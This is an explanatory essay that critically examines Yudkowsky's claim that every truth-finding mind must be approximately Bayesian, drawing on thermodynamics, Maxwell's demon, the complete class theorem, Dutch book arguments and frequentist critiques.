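# Yudkowsky's "Searching for Bayes-Structure": must every working mind be approximately Bayesian?

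## What does the essay claim, and does the second law of thermodynamics support it?

*Searching for Bayes-Structure* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It appeared on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 28 February 2008. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that reaches true beliefs must be doing something at least roughly Bayesian, whether or not it represents probabilities. Otherwise, he says, it would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system does not fall.

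The essay relies on two others from the same week. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* explains the physics, and *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* applies it to people who believe things without evidence.

### Bayes' rule, entropy and mutual information

To revise a belief on evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. Suppose a lamp in a locked room is on one day in five, so the prior odds that it is on today are 1 to 4. A sensor reports the lamp's state correctly 90% of the time, whether the lamp is on or off. Today the sensor reads "on". That reading is nine times as probable if the lamp is on as if it is off (0.9 against 0.1), so the posterior odds are 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

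Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible states. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and four equally likely states have two. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one system, M, reduces uncertainty about another, Y: I(M;Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − H(M,Y), where H(M) and H(Y) are the entropies of each system and H(M,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die out of sight and tells you only whether the result is odd or even. Your uncertainty about the roll falls from two bits to one, so the report and the roll share one bit of mutual information.

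### Three claims of different strength

Yudkowsky moves quickly between claims that need separating. The weak claim concerns a mind that starts with no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits. Yudkowsky argues that in between, the mind must have encountered evidence and processed some of it, "however inefficiently, in the right direction according to Bayes".

The middle claim, a paragraph later, is that "any part of a cognitive process that contributes usefully to truth-finding" has some Bayes-structure. This is Yudkowsky's name for whatever makes conclusions shift with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. He adds the important qualification that the structure may be "only apparent in the context of surrounding processes".

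Yudkowsky makes the strong claim in a companion essay, *Beautiful Probability*. He says that any shortcut for the exact calculation succeeds only to the extent that it approximates "the ideal Bayesian calculation", and that its failures come from departing from it. Thermodynamics has no direct bearing on this claim, because two statistical methods can take in the same data and use the same amount of energy, yet differ in how well they use the data.

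Yudkowsky restated his view in 2016 in a Scientific American interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that anyone who arrives at a well-calibrated 99% belief must have had good enough priors and strong enough evidence, and added, "That's not a normative demand, it's a law." He compared this to a car being unable to run without dissipating entropy. Asked about the hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, he said that the brain probably isn't literally Bayesian, any more than a Honda contains a Carnot engine (the idealised engine that sets the upper limit on efficiency). So the law is supposed to constrain what a mind achieves without specifying how the mind works.

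### The argument from physics

The physical argument starts from Liouville's theorem. The states that a closed system might be in form a region of phase space, whose dimensions are the positions and momenta of all the particles. As the system evolves, the region moves and changes shape, but its volume stays the same, and different starting states never merge into one.

Yudkowsky's example has two parts, X with eight possible states and Y with four. X starts in state X1, and Y could be in any of its four. The laws of physics might carry the four joint possibilities to X2Y1, X4Y1, X6Y1 and X8Y1. Y's entropy would then fall from two bits to zero while X's rose from zero to two, which is roughly what a refrigerator does. The laws cannot carry all four possibilities to X2Y1. Entropy still seems to grow in practice because the region of possible states gets tangled and observers stop tracking its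 exact shape. Someone who remembers only that X is in one of the states from X2 to X8 would calculate an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, when the true figure is 2.

Next comes Maxwell's demon, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell first described in a letter of 1867. The demon watches the molecules of a gas and works a shutter so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. That would produce a temperature difference, and so usable work, from nothing. Yudkowsky considers a demon M that already knows which of four states the gas Y is in:

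- M1Y1 goes to M1Y1
- M2Y2 goes to M2Y1
- M3Y3 goes to M3Y1
- M4Y4 goes to M4Y1

At the start, M and Y each have two bits of entropy and share two, so H(M,Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. At the end, M has two bits, Y has none, and they share nothing, so the total is still two bits. The demon has used up its knowledge to cool the gas without violating the second law.

Yudkowsky then argues that if knowledge about a system can be used to cool it, gaining that knowledge without doing work would allow cooling without work, which would violate the second law. He concludes that one system cannot gain mutual information about another without "(a) interacting with it and (b) doing thermodynamic work".

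Part (a) is right, but the second law isn't really what makes it right. Let the demon's memory start blank, in state M1, with the gas in any of its four states. Copying carries M1Y1 to M1Y1, M1Y2 to M2Y2, and so on. Four states go to four states. The demon gains two bits of information, the joint entropy stays at two bits, and Liouville's theorem allows it. It would allow it even if the memory came to match the gas by telepathy, because the demon would be using up a blank memory, which is itself a store of order. Telepathy fails for a simpler reason: if two systems evolve separately, nothing in the one can come to depend on the state of the other. (The contact may be indirect. Reading a newspaper counts.)

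Part (b) depends on the initial state of the memory. If the memory starts out scrambled, with two bits of entropy unrelated to the gas, the joint entropy of the gas and memory is four bits. A perfect copy reduces it to two, so the other two bits have to go somewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. On this accounting, the demon has to expel entropy to clear its memory, not to look at the gas.

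### Does the cost lie in measuring or in erasing?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, physicists have argued about this since 1929, when Leo Szilard imagined an engine with a single molecule in a box. A demon slides in a partition, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition outwards. Each cycle yields up to kT ln 2 of work (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Szilard, and later Léon Brillouin, thought that acquiring the information must use at least as much work. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that the step that unavoidably uses work is resetting a bit, since a reset takes two possible states to one.

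In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, the physicist Charles Bennett explains that copying unknown data onto a blank register is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank. In principle, the demon can therefore measure without dissipating energy, but it must dissipate energy when it clears its memory for the next round.

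Yudkowsky mentions all this in a parenthesis and calls the distinction "just a matter of words and perspective". That's half right. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, derived a lower bound on the two costs together:

W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT × I

Here I is the mutual information between the memory and the thing it measured, in natural units (one bit is ln 2). Neither measuring nor erasing has a minimum work requirement of its own. In their worked example, the memory is one particle in a box with a partition. If the partition divides the box into equal halves, measuring takes no work and erasing takes kT ln 2. If the "0" side takes up four fifths of the box, erasing takes no work and measuring takes kT ln 2. The sum, which is what Yudkowsky's argument needs, is the same either way, but the split between measuring and erasing depends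 on the memory's physical design.

Some of this is still in dispute. In *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, Kastner (2025) argues from quantum uncertainty that confining the molecule to one side already generates k ln 2 of entropy, before anyone learns which side it is on. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that Landauer's principle depends on the second law and so can't be used to defend that law against the demon. Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit. Neither point much weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because he assumes the second law and needs only the total entropy change.

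Yudkowsky's claim that the second law itself is "inherently Bayesian" is harder to defend. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi supposes that thermodynamic entropy is an observer's uncertainty about the particles, and that the observer updates by Bayes' rule after each measurement. Measurements reduce uncertainty on average, so entropy would fall over time, contradicting the second law. Shalizi prefers to avoid this conclusion by denying that entropy is uncertainty. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that measurements, or the erasures that prepare for them, use work. *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2015) later derived versions of the law that include the observer's updates, so the second law and Bayesian updating can be reconciled with some care. The weak claim is unaffected either way, because it depends only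 on the bound on the total work for measurement and erasure.

That bound is so tiny, though, that a brain could reason terribly without coming near it. Yudkowsky told Horgan that each synaptic operation in the brain uses around a million times the theoretical minimum energy for an irreversible binary operation.

One result seems to get closer to good reasoning. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies a system that a fluctuating signal pushes around. The system's state carries some information about the present signal (memory), and part of that is also information about the next signal (prediction). The paper proves that the work the system wastes, on average, each time the signal changes equals kT times the difference between memory and prediction, a difference it calls "nostalgia". A system that keeps a memory and runs at maximal efficiency therefore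 has to be predictive. But this requirement applies only to maximally efficient systems, so a wasteful one can keep useless memories.

### Information without truth, and truth without information

If the lamp in the earlier example is on half the time, a device that always believes the 90% sensor has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. A device that always believes the opposite of the reading has the same 0.53 bits, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten.

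Thermodynamics doesn't distinguish between these two memories. If the "lamp" were the molecule in Szilard's engine, a demon could run the engine equally well on either memory, just by switching the side where it attaches the pulley. It could extract at most 0.37 kT of work with either one. The prediction result doesn't distinguish between them either, because a state that is reliably wrong about the next signal carries as much information about it as one that is reliably right.

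So the second law doesn't supply "the right direction". Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was talking about minds that arrive at true beliefs, which the contrary device doesn't do. But then the direction comes from the assumption that the beliefs are true and from some way of saying which internal state counts as which belief, and physics provides neither.

The problem gets worse if the lamp is rarely on, say 1% of the time. We can see this by comparing the copying device with one that has no sensor and reports "off" every day.

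| Device | Lamp is on | Information about the lamp | How often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the sensor | 50% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Believes the opposite of the sensor | 50% of the time | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Copies the sensor | 1% of the time | 0.025 bits | 90% |
| Always believes "off" | 1% of the time | 0 bits | 99% |

The device with no information is more accurate, and Bayes' rule explains why. An "on" reading multiplies the prior odds that the lamp is lit, 1 to 99, by nine. That gives 1 to 11, or about 8%, so an ideal Bayesian would also guess "off" every day. Its confidence that the lamp is lit would still vary, from about 8% after an "on" reading to 0.1% after an "off" reading. This information improves its guesses only when missing a lit lamp is more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm.

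Part of the weak claim is still true. A guess that is statistically independent of the lamp's state can't be right more often than the lamp's more common state occurs. To do better than 50% on the first lamp, or better than 99% on the second, a device must hold some information about the lamp's state. This is a useful result, but it's a theorem of probability, and you can prove it without thermodynamics.

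The default "off" may have been a lucky guess, or somebody may have already known that the lamp is rarely on and built that in. *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* allows for lucky guesses and says only that you aren't entitled to expect them. Someone who blindly guesses the states of ten fair lamps will get them all right about once in a thousand tries.

### What early readers objected

One of the first readers to object in 2008 had this second possibility in mind. Evolution tends to weed out brains whose beliefs don't match the world, so genes could direct a brain to grow with accurate beliefs that it never inferred from anything. One reader replied that the claim is about gains in information, and that starting from zero just makes the explanation easier. Another said that natural selection is itself Bayesian inference, with gene frequencies as the priors and fitness as the likelihood.

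The algebra behind that second reply is sound. Under pure selection, each type's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. If two types start at 50% each and one leaves three times as many offspring, the next generation is 75% to 25%. A Bayesian with even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of three gets the same numbers. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) even identifies fitness with likelihood.

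Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that the match between selection and Bayesian updating holds only for selection without mutation in infinite populations, and mutation is where new variants come from. Many processes of proportional growth share the same equation without being inference. In an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi states the relation in the other direction, saying that Bayesian updating has the form of selection without variation. Selection also favours animals that reproduce more, even if their beliefs are less accurate. An animal that bolts at every rustle is nearly always wrong that a predator is there, but it may well outbreed a neighbour with calibrated beliefs.

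The weak claim can still hold for inherited knowledge if the ancestors' encounters with the world count as the evidence. But the original objector saw that if the "mind" that did the inference is the whole evolutionary history, the claim implies much less about what any particular brain is doing.

A Bayesian program with the right data can still produce garbage if its prior is wrong. One of the essay's defenders denied this in a second exchange, but Yudkowsky himself said it can happen. In his view, truth-finding implies Bayes-structure, but not the reverse. Suppose a reasoner gives the true hypothesis prior odds of one to a trillion. Ten independent readings from a 90% sensor, all pointing the right way, each multiply the odds by nine, or by about 3.5 billion in all. The reasoner has updated flawlessly and is still more than 99% sure that the hypothesis is false. With a prior of exactly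 zero, no amount of data would help. This is presumably why the 2016 version requires good priors as well as strong evidence. But a "good" prior here can only mean one that gave enough weight to what turned out to be true, and no one can use thermodynamics to identify that prior in advance.

The third objection is that the claim is empty. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, put the essay up for discussion again, a commenter called Shmi asked what "vaguely Bayesian" meant. If it meant only extrapolating from past experience without calculating anything, Shmi wrote, the claim was "vacuously true and so not much of an insight". Shmi asked for someone to explain any further meaning, but nobody in the thread did.

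The charge is too harsh for the weak claim. Many people believe they can do reliably better than the base rate on a matter they have had no contact with, even indirectly, and the weak claim does rule that out.

The middle claim is harder to defend. To get today's reading right, the sensor has to erase yesterday's from its memory. That step contributes to finding the truth, but all it does is destroy information. Taken alone, it has no Bayes-structure, so the claim is false. It does have Bayes-structure "in the context of surrounding processes", but by that standard so does the battery. The second law can't settle the question, because it applies to the total entropy of the whole system before and after, not to what each part contributed to finding the truth.

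Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He writes that knowing a form of cognition is Bayesian isn't very helpful if you don't know how it is Bayesian. Someone who can't trace the flow of probability in detail has "nothing but a password", or at best a hint about what an answer would look like. To show how a particular method is Bayesian, someone has to write down the prior and likelihoods it is supposed to embody and check that its output follows from them.

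## Do other statistical methods work only because they approximate Bayes?

Statistics is the natural place to test the strong claim because statisticians write their methods as formulas, which anyone can compare with a Bayesian calculation. Many statisticians are frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over repeated use, which doesn't require a prior. Yudkowsky thinks that when a frequentist method works, it's because it comes close to what an ideal Bayesian would do.

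### Laws and tools

In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky says that old-school statisticians think in terms of tools, while he thinks in terms of laws. He again compares Bayesian calculation to a Carnot engine, which can't power a car but sets a limit on efficiency that no car can beat. For example, an engine that draws heat from a reservoir at 600 kelvin and sheds the waste into one at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work. Likewise, he argues, the exact Bayesian calculation is often intractable, but no method gets a more accurate answer from the same knowledge. If a method seems to do so, it must be using knowledge that somebody left out of the Bayesian calculation.

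He refined this in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), partly in answer to the critic David Chapman. There he separates descriptive truths, normative ideals and prescriptions. The fact that a maze has a shortest path is a descriptive truth. Walking that path is a normative ideal for someone who cares only about distance. "Keep your left hand on the wall" is a prescription, and a good one for a walker with a poor memory. Yudkowsky wants readers to see Bayes' rule first as a descriptive truth, namely that no other way of updating on an observation has a higher expected score.

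The maze example also shows a weakness in the strong claim. Yudkowsky points out that a walker following the left-hand rule should turn left even if the maze's owner truthfully says that the shortest path goes right, because leaving the wall once could leave the walker circling an island of walls forever. So moving one step closer to the ideal can make a method much worse. An ideal may well exist, but that doesn't mean other methods work to the extent that they resemble it.

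### Least squares as a Bayesian calculation

Yudkowsky's statistical example is linear regression. To predict y from x, ordinary least squares picks the weight w that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − wx)². If the noise in y is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with variance 1, the likelihood of the data is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wx)²/2), so the weight with the smallest squared error also has the highest likelihood. Under a flat prior, which treats all weights as equally probable, it also has the highest posterior probability.

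Regularised least squares, or ridge regression, penalises large weights by minimising Σ(y − wx)² + w². A Bayesian gets the same answer from a Gaussian prior on w with mean 0 and variance 1.

For a single data point, x = 1 and y = 2, least squares gives w = 2, which fits the point perfectly. Ridge minimises (2 − w)² + w², which gives w = 1. The Bayesian posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance ½, so the ridge estimate is both its peak and its mean. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, call the frequentist and Bayesian routes to such estimates "mathematically identical" and leave the choice of philosophy to the reader.

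Which estimate is better depends on the true weight, w. If we keep x = 1 and redraw the noise many times, the average squared error of least squares is 1 whatever w is. Ridge halves every reading, so its average squared error is (1 + w²)/4.

| True weight | Error of least squares | Error of ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average over the prior | 1 | 0.5 |

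No method beats ridge's 0.5 on the last row, but that figure is an average over the prior, as is Yudkowsky's "expected score." If the true weight is 3, ridge, which is the exact Bayesian calculation here, has two and a half times the error of least squares.

Yudkowsky would say that anyone with reason to expect a weight of 3 should have put that in the prior. That's fair, but the analogy with Carnot is weak here. The Carnot limit depends on two temperatures, which anyone can measure, and there is no comparable way to measure the prior that the Bayesian limit depends on.

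### The theorems behind the claim

Yudkowsky relies on several theorems that seem to single out Bayesian reasoning. The physicist Richard Cox published one in 1946. He assumed that a real number represents how plausible a proposition is, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. According to the theorem, any system that meets these assumptions can be rescaled into ordinary probability.

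Cox's assumptions aren't quite enough to guarantee probability. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011) constructed a system with finitely many possibilities that satisfies them but can't be rescaled into probability. Cox's proof needs an equation to hold for every triple of numbers in a range, and a finite set of possibilities doesn't supply enough of them. Halpern later acknowledged in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox had stated the necessary assumption in his first paper, but still considers it a strong one. Terenin and Draper note that most of the correct proofs don't even cover a roll of two dice. Their own version does, by assuming that the rules stay consistent when you imagine the same situation happening again.

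The Dutch book argument is that anyone whose beliefs break the probability axioms is open to a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation. That person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and together pay exactly $1, so the person loses 2 cents whether or not the claim is true.

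A version of the argument covers updating. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) describes a series of bets, some placed before the evidence arrives and some after, on which a person who breaks Bayes' rule loses two cents whatever happens. But in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow points out that the theorem holds only if the things you might learn exclude one another. If you might learn that a card is red or that it's an ace, the theorem doesn't apply, because both could be true. People who update in some other way may then avoid a sure loss too.

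The Dutch book argument also doesn't show which imperfect bettors lose more. If a winning ticket on a fair coin pays $1, someone who buys both heads and tails at 51 cents each loses 2 cents a toss. A bettor who is always 90% sure of heads is coherent, but loses an average of 40 cents a toss by paying 90 cents for a ticket on heads.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, applies most directly to statistical methods. A method's risk is its average loss in a given possible world. One method dominates another if its risk is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. With two possible worlds, you can plot each method as a point, with its risk in one world on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical. Tossing a coin to choose between two methods gives you the points in between, so the region of possible methods has no dents.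 Undominated methods lie on its lower left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the prior odds at which the method is the best choice.

With infinitely many possible worlds, the theorem needs further conditions. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, list compactness and continuity conditions, which stop methods from running off to infinity or changing their risk abruptly. Under these conditions, every undominated method is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of methods that are. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) explains that if the conditions fail, an undominated method may not be Bayesian at all, and a Bayesian method may be dominated. The paper restores an exact match between undominated and Bayesian methods, without the conditions, by allowing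 priors that give infinitesimal weight to some possibilities, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

The theorem does reveal real mistakes. A forecaster who always uses the frequency of heads so far as the chance of heads on the next toss will forecast 0% if the first three tosses are tails. If the next toss is a head, the penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule is infinite. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a Bayesian rule, which adds half a head and half a tail to the count, does better for every possible bias of the coin.

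But another of their forecasters is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and never changes that forecast. No method dominates this one, because any method that forecasts differently does worse if the rate really is 30%. If the true rate is 70%, this forecaster's average loss stays at 0.95, while the lowest possible is 0.61. In a simulation with an equally lopsided coin, forecasting the observed frequency (kept just short of 0 and 1) reduced the loss to 0.62 after 50 tosses.

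So the theorems rule out some ways of reasoning, but none of them identifies a good prior or shows that a method closer to coherence performs better than one further away.

### Two researchers with the same data

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky admires, described a case on which Bayesians and frequentists disagree. Two medical researchers test the same treatment. One planned to stop after 100 patients, and the other to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures.

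For a Bayesian, both researchers have the same evidence. If the cure rate is p, the probability of each researcher's data is some constant times p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰. The stopping rule affects only the constant, which cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The data favour a cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by (0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.4)³⁰, or about 8.7 to 1. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that a researcher's private intentions could change the strength of the evidence.

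A frequentist asks how often each procedure would mislead. If the true cure rate is 60%, the researcher with the fixed plan would see 70 or more cures about 2.5% of the time. The other researcher, testing after every patient with no upper limit, would eventually pass any fixed significance threshold, even though the true cure rate is still 60%. A regulator who has to approve treatments has good reason to care how often a procedure misleads.

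Yudkowsky concludes that at least one of the frequentist analyses must discard relevant information or do the wrong calculation. I think that's too quick, because asking which hypothesis the data support is different from asking how often a procedure raises false alarms.

The schools have also moved closer together. Polson and Zantedeschi describe tests that keep their error rate no matter when the researcher stops, and a plain likelihood ratio is one of them. If the true rate is 60%, the chance that the likelihood ratio favouring 70% over 60% ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most one in 20. The second researcher could have used this test and stopped at will, although a ratio of 8.7 to 1 wouldn't have been significant at the 5% level. This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the test uses his preferred measure of evidence, but it still guarantees an error rate and needs no prior.

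### The case for frequentist methods

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2014) criticizes the arguments from Dutch books and the complete class theorem. He isn't much worried by Dutch books. He says a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars shouldn't delay it to check that no subset of the trades loses money. He objects that the complete class theorem identifies only local optima, meaning methods that nobody can improve on across the board, many of which are terrible. He would rather have a method that can be slightly improved but is close to the best.

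His main example is online learning. Suppose you know nothing about horses, but you hear tips from a billion people before each race. A standard algorithm gives every tipster equal weight at first. After each race, it multiplies each tipster's weight by a factor that is smaller the more that tipster lost. It then picks a tipster to follow in the next race at random, with probability proportional to weight. If the best and worst results of a race are a dollar apart, then after 1,000 races you can expect to be within about 10 cents a race of the best tipster. This holds however the races turn out, even if someone is rigging them, as long as the riggers can't foresee your random picks.

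Multiplying weights after each result looks a lot like Bayes' rule. Steinhardt himself notes that the strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. For other losses, it's a different update. In both cases, the guarantee holds even if no tipster is right about how horses work and no prior describes the races well.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was defending a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox. When a frequentist algorithm works, he wrote, "there's supposed to be a Bayesian explanation of why it works". To change his mind, someone would have to refute the theorems and produce a rival theory that survives the same scrutiny. He said that a theory of knowledge loses credibility if it gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He also admitted that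 he understood the complete class theorem least. His test is reasonable for an ideal, but "well-calibrated prior knowledge" assumes away the difficulty Steinhardt raised.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, adds that a good reasoner should converge on the truth and be calibrated, and that coherence doesn't guarantee either. It also disputes Yudkowsky's example of least squares, because that method doesn't give the Bayesian estimate under any proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1).

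You can check this with the single data point. When x = 1 and the noise has variance 1, the posterior mean is y + m′(y)/m(y), where m(y) is the probability density of the reading y, averaged over the prior, and m′(y) is its slope. The least-squares estimate is always y. For the posterior mean to always equal y too, m would have to be flat from minus infinity to infinity, which no probability density can be. One Bayesian commenter answered that a very wide prior will do. With a prior variance of 10,000, the estimate is 1.9998 instead of 2. That difference is trivial in practice, but here the Bayesian calculation approximates least squares, which is the reverse of what the strong claim says.

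The point about convergence is more serious. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs will settle on the truth with probability 1. But Gelman and Shalizi explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that this probability is the Bayesian's own prior probability. A Bayesian whose prior leaves out the truth is equally certain of converging on it. In problems with infinitely many parameters, such as estimating a curve of unknown shape, a Bayesian can fail to converge on the truth even with a prior that seems to leave nothing out. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published counterexamples in 1986. A statistics text quoted in the LessWrong post concludes from them only that not every prior is suitable for such problems.

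In the ridge example, the Bayesian's 95% interval for the weight after a reading of 2 runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. If the true weight is 3, intervals calculated this way contain it only about 41% of the time, so they are poorly calibrated for that weight.

Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage without a prior. For any forecasting formula, you can record the size of its errors on 19 cases not used to build it. If the next case comes from the same source, so that the 20 errors were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new error has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. The forecast plus or minus the largest of those 19 errors will therefore cover the next outcome at least 95% of the time. Polson and Zantedeschi state the general result, which holds for finite samples. The guarantee fails if conditions change between the old cases and the new one, and a bad formula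 produces uselessly wide intervals. A Bayesian may well be able to explain why one formula gives narrower intervals than another, but the coverage comes from the symmetry among the 20 cases.

### Using Bayesian methods without the philosophy

Andrew Gelman is one of the best-known Bayesian statisticians, but he and Shalizi reject the idea that scientists learn by moving probability between hypotheses. They argue that hardly any statistician believes the true model is among those under consideration, so an honest prior probability for the whole set would be 0, not 1. They treat the prior as a testable assumption that stabilises estimates, much like the penalty in ridge regression.

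When every model in the set is false, Bayesian updating concentrates on the one closest to the distribution of the data. That model may not be accurate about what the scientist cares about. If two models are equally close, the posterior can swing between them forever. Gelman and Shalizi therefore simulate new data from the fitted model and look for ways it differs from the real data.

They give an example from American elections. Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit the data, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian inference let them fit such a detailed model to small samples,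 but they never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

Yudkowsky can answer that an ideal Bayesian never needs to step outside the prior, because it already contains every hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can hope to write such a prior down. They say that adding a catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" is also more than a small technical fix, because even if someone could calculate its likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. Yudkowsky's own advice to scientists is fairly close to theirs. In his reply to Steinhardt, he recommended checking whether even the best hypothesis scores far below the score we would expect if it were true, as a sign that some of the experiments have gone wrong.

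### Does a Bayesian reading explain why a method works?

The LessWrong post ends with the complaint that almost any algorithm, however bad, can be given a Bayesian interpretation. The stubborn coin forecaster, for example, has a flawless one. So having a Bayesian interpretation can't be what makes a method work.

Some Bayesian readings of a method do help predict how well it will work. If ridge regression amounts to a belief that the weight is probably within 1 or 2 of zero, it should do well when that's true and badly when the weight is large, and the table above shows that it does. Shrinking the estimate reduces its scatter but adds a systematic error that grows with the true weight, so a frequentist would make the same prediction, and neither explanation seems deeper.

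Yudkowsky's Bayesian reading of least squares is less helpful, because it assumes Gaussian noise and least squares doesn't need it. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the data, if the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose x = 1, the noise is always +1 or −1, and three readings are 2, 2 and 4. Least squares estimates the weight as their average, 2.67. A Bayesian who knows how the noise behaves can deduce that the weight is 3. Yudkowsky is right that the exact calculation does better and explains why least squares falls short. But least squares gets as close as it does because independent errors tend to cancel, and the Gaussian likelihood he reads into it is false here.

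Sometimes a method's Bayesian interpretation comes late or not at all. Medical researchers often use David Cox's proportional hazards model to estimate how a treatment affects survival without modelling how the underlying risk changes over time. According to the LessWrong post, justifying the model in Bayesian terms requires a prior so strange that nobody would have found the method that way. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay who works on causal inference mentioned an algorithm that recovers which variables are related to which. The commenter knew of nobody who could write down the likelihood for some of the structures it can handle.

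A reasonable test of a Bayesian reading is whether you can use it to predict when the method will fail. The Bayesian reading of ridge regression passes, but the flat-prior reading of least squares mostly doesn't, because you couldn't predict from it that least squares will hold up when the noise isn't Gaussian.

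## Does the ideal apply to minds with limited computing power?

An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs without having to work any of them out. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Yudkowsky raised the issue in a parenthesis near the end of his 2008 essay on the second law of thermodynamics. In the version reprinted by Read the Sequences, he sets aside the discovery of logical truths as a complication he is still thinking through. He writes that what he has said so far is true of the logically omniscient, and that "any lesser mind will necessarily be less efficient".

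### Learning without looking

About one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. If you're given one of these numbers and find that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, the chance that it's prime rises to about one in 61. If no prime below 1,000 divides it, the chance is about one in 19, and a full primality test determines whether it's prime. These calculations make your beliefs more accurate even though you haven't observed anything new.

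The weak claim doesn't cover learning logical truths, such as whether a given number is prime. The number already determines the answer, so the answer has zero bits of entropy. Yudkowsky accepts this, and notes that a reversible computer could work out logical truths using as little energy as you like.

Each step in testing whether a large number is prime still looks like Bayes' rule. A third of all numbers are divisible by 3 and no large prime is, so finding that the number isn't divisible by 3 multiplies the probability that it's prime by 1.5. But this treats the number as a random draw, and an ideal Bayesian who has seen the number already knows whether it's prime.

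Ordinary evidence has the same problem. In public-key encryption, the scrambled message and the public key together determine the original message, so an eavesdropper who has both has all the information about it, measured in bits. An ideal Bayesian would read the message at once, but a real eavesdropper can't. The weak claim is still true here, but a mind can have the evidence that the claim requires and be unable to use it.

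### Prices for unproved statements

Under probability theory, a coherent reasoner can't be unsure about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. The probability axioms require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

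The Dutch book argument is too demanding for the same reason, since a bookie who knows one logical fact that you don't can take your money. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require protection only against bookies who also have limited computing power.

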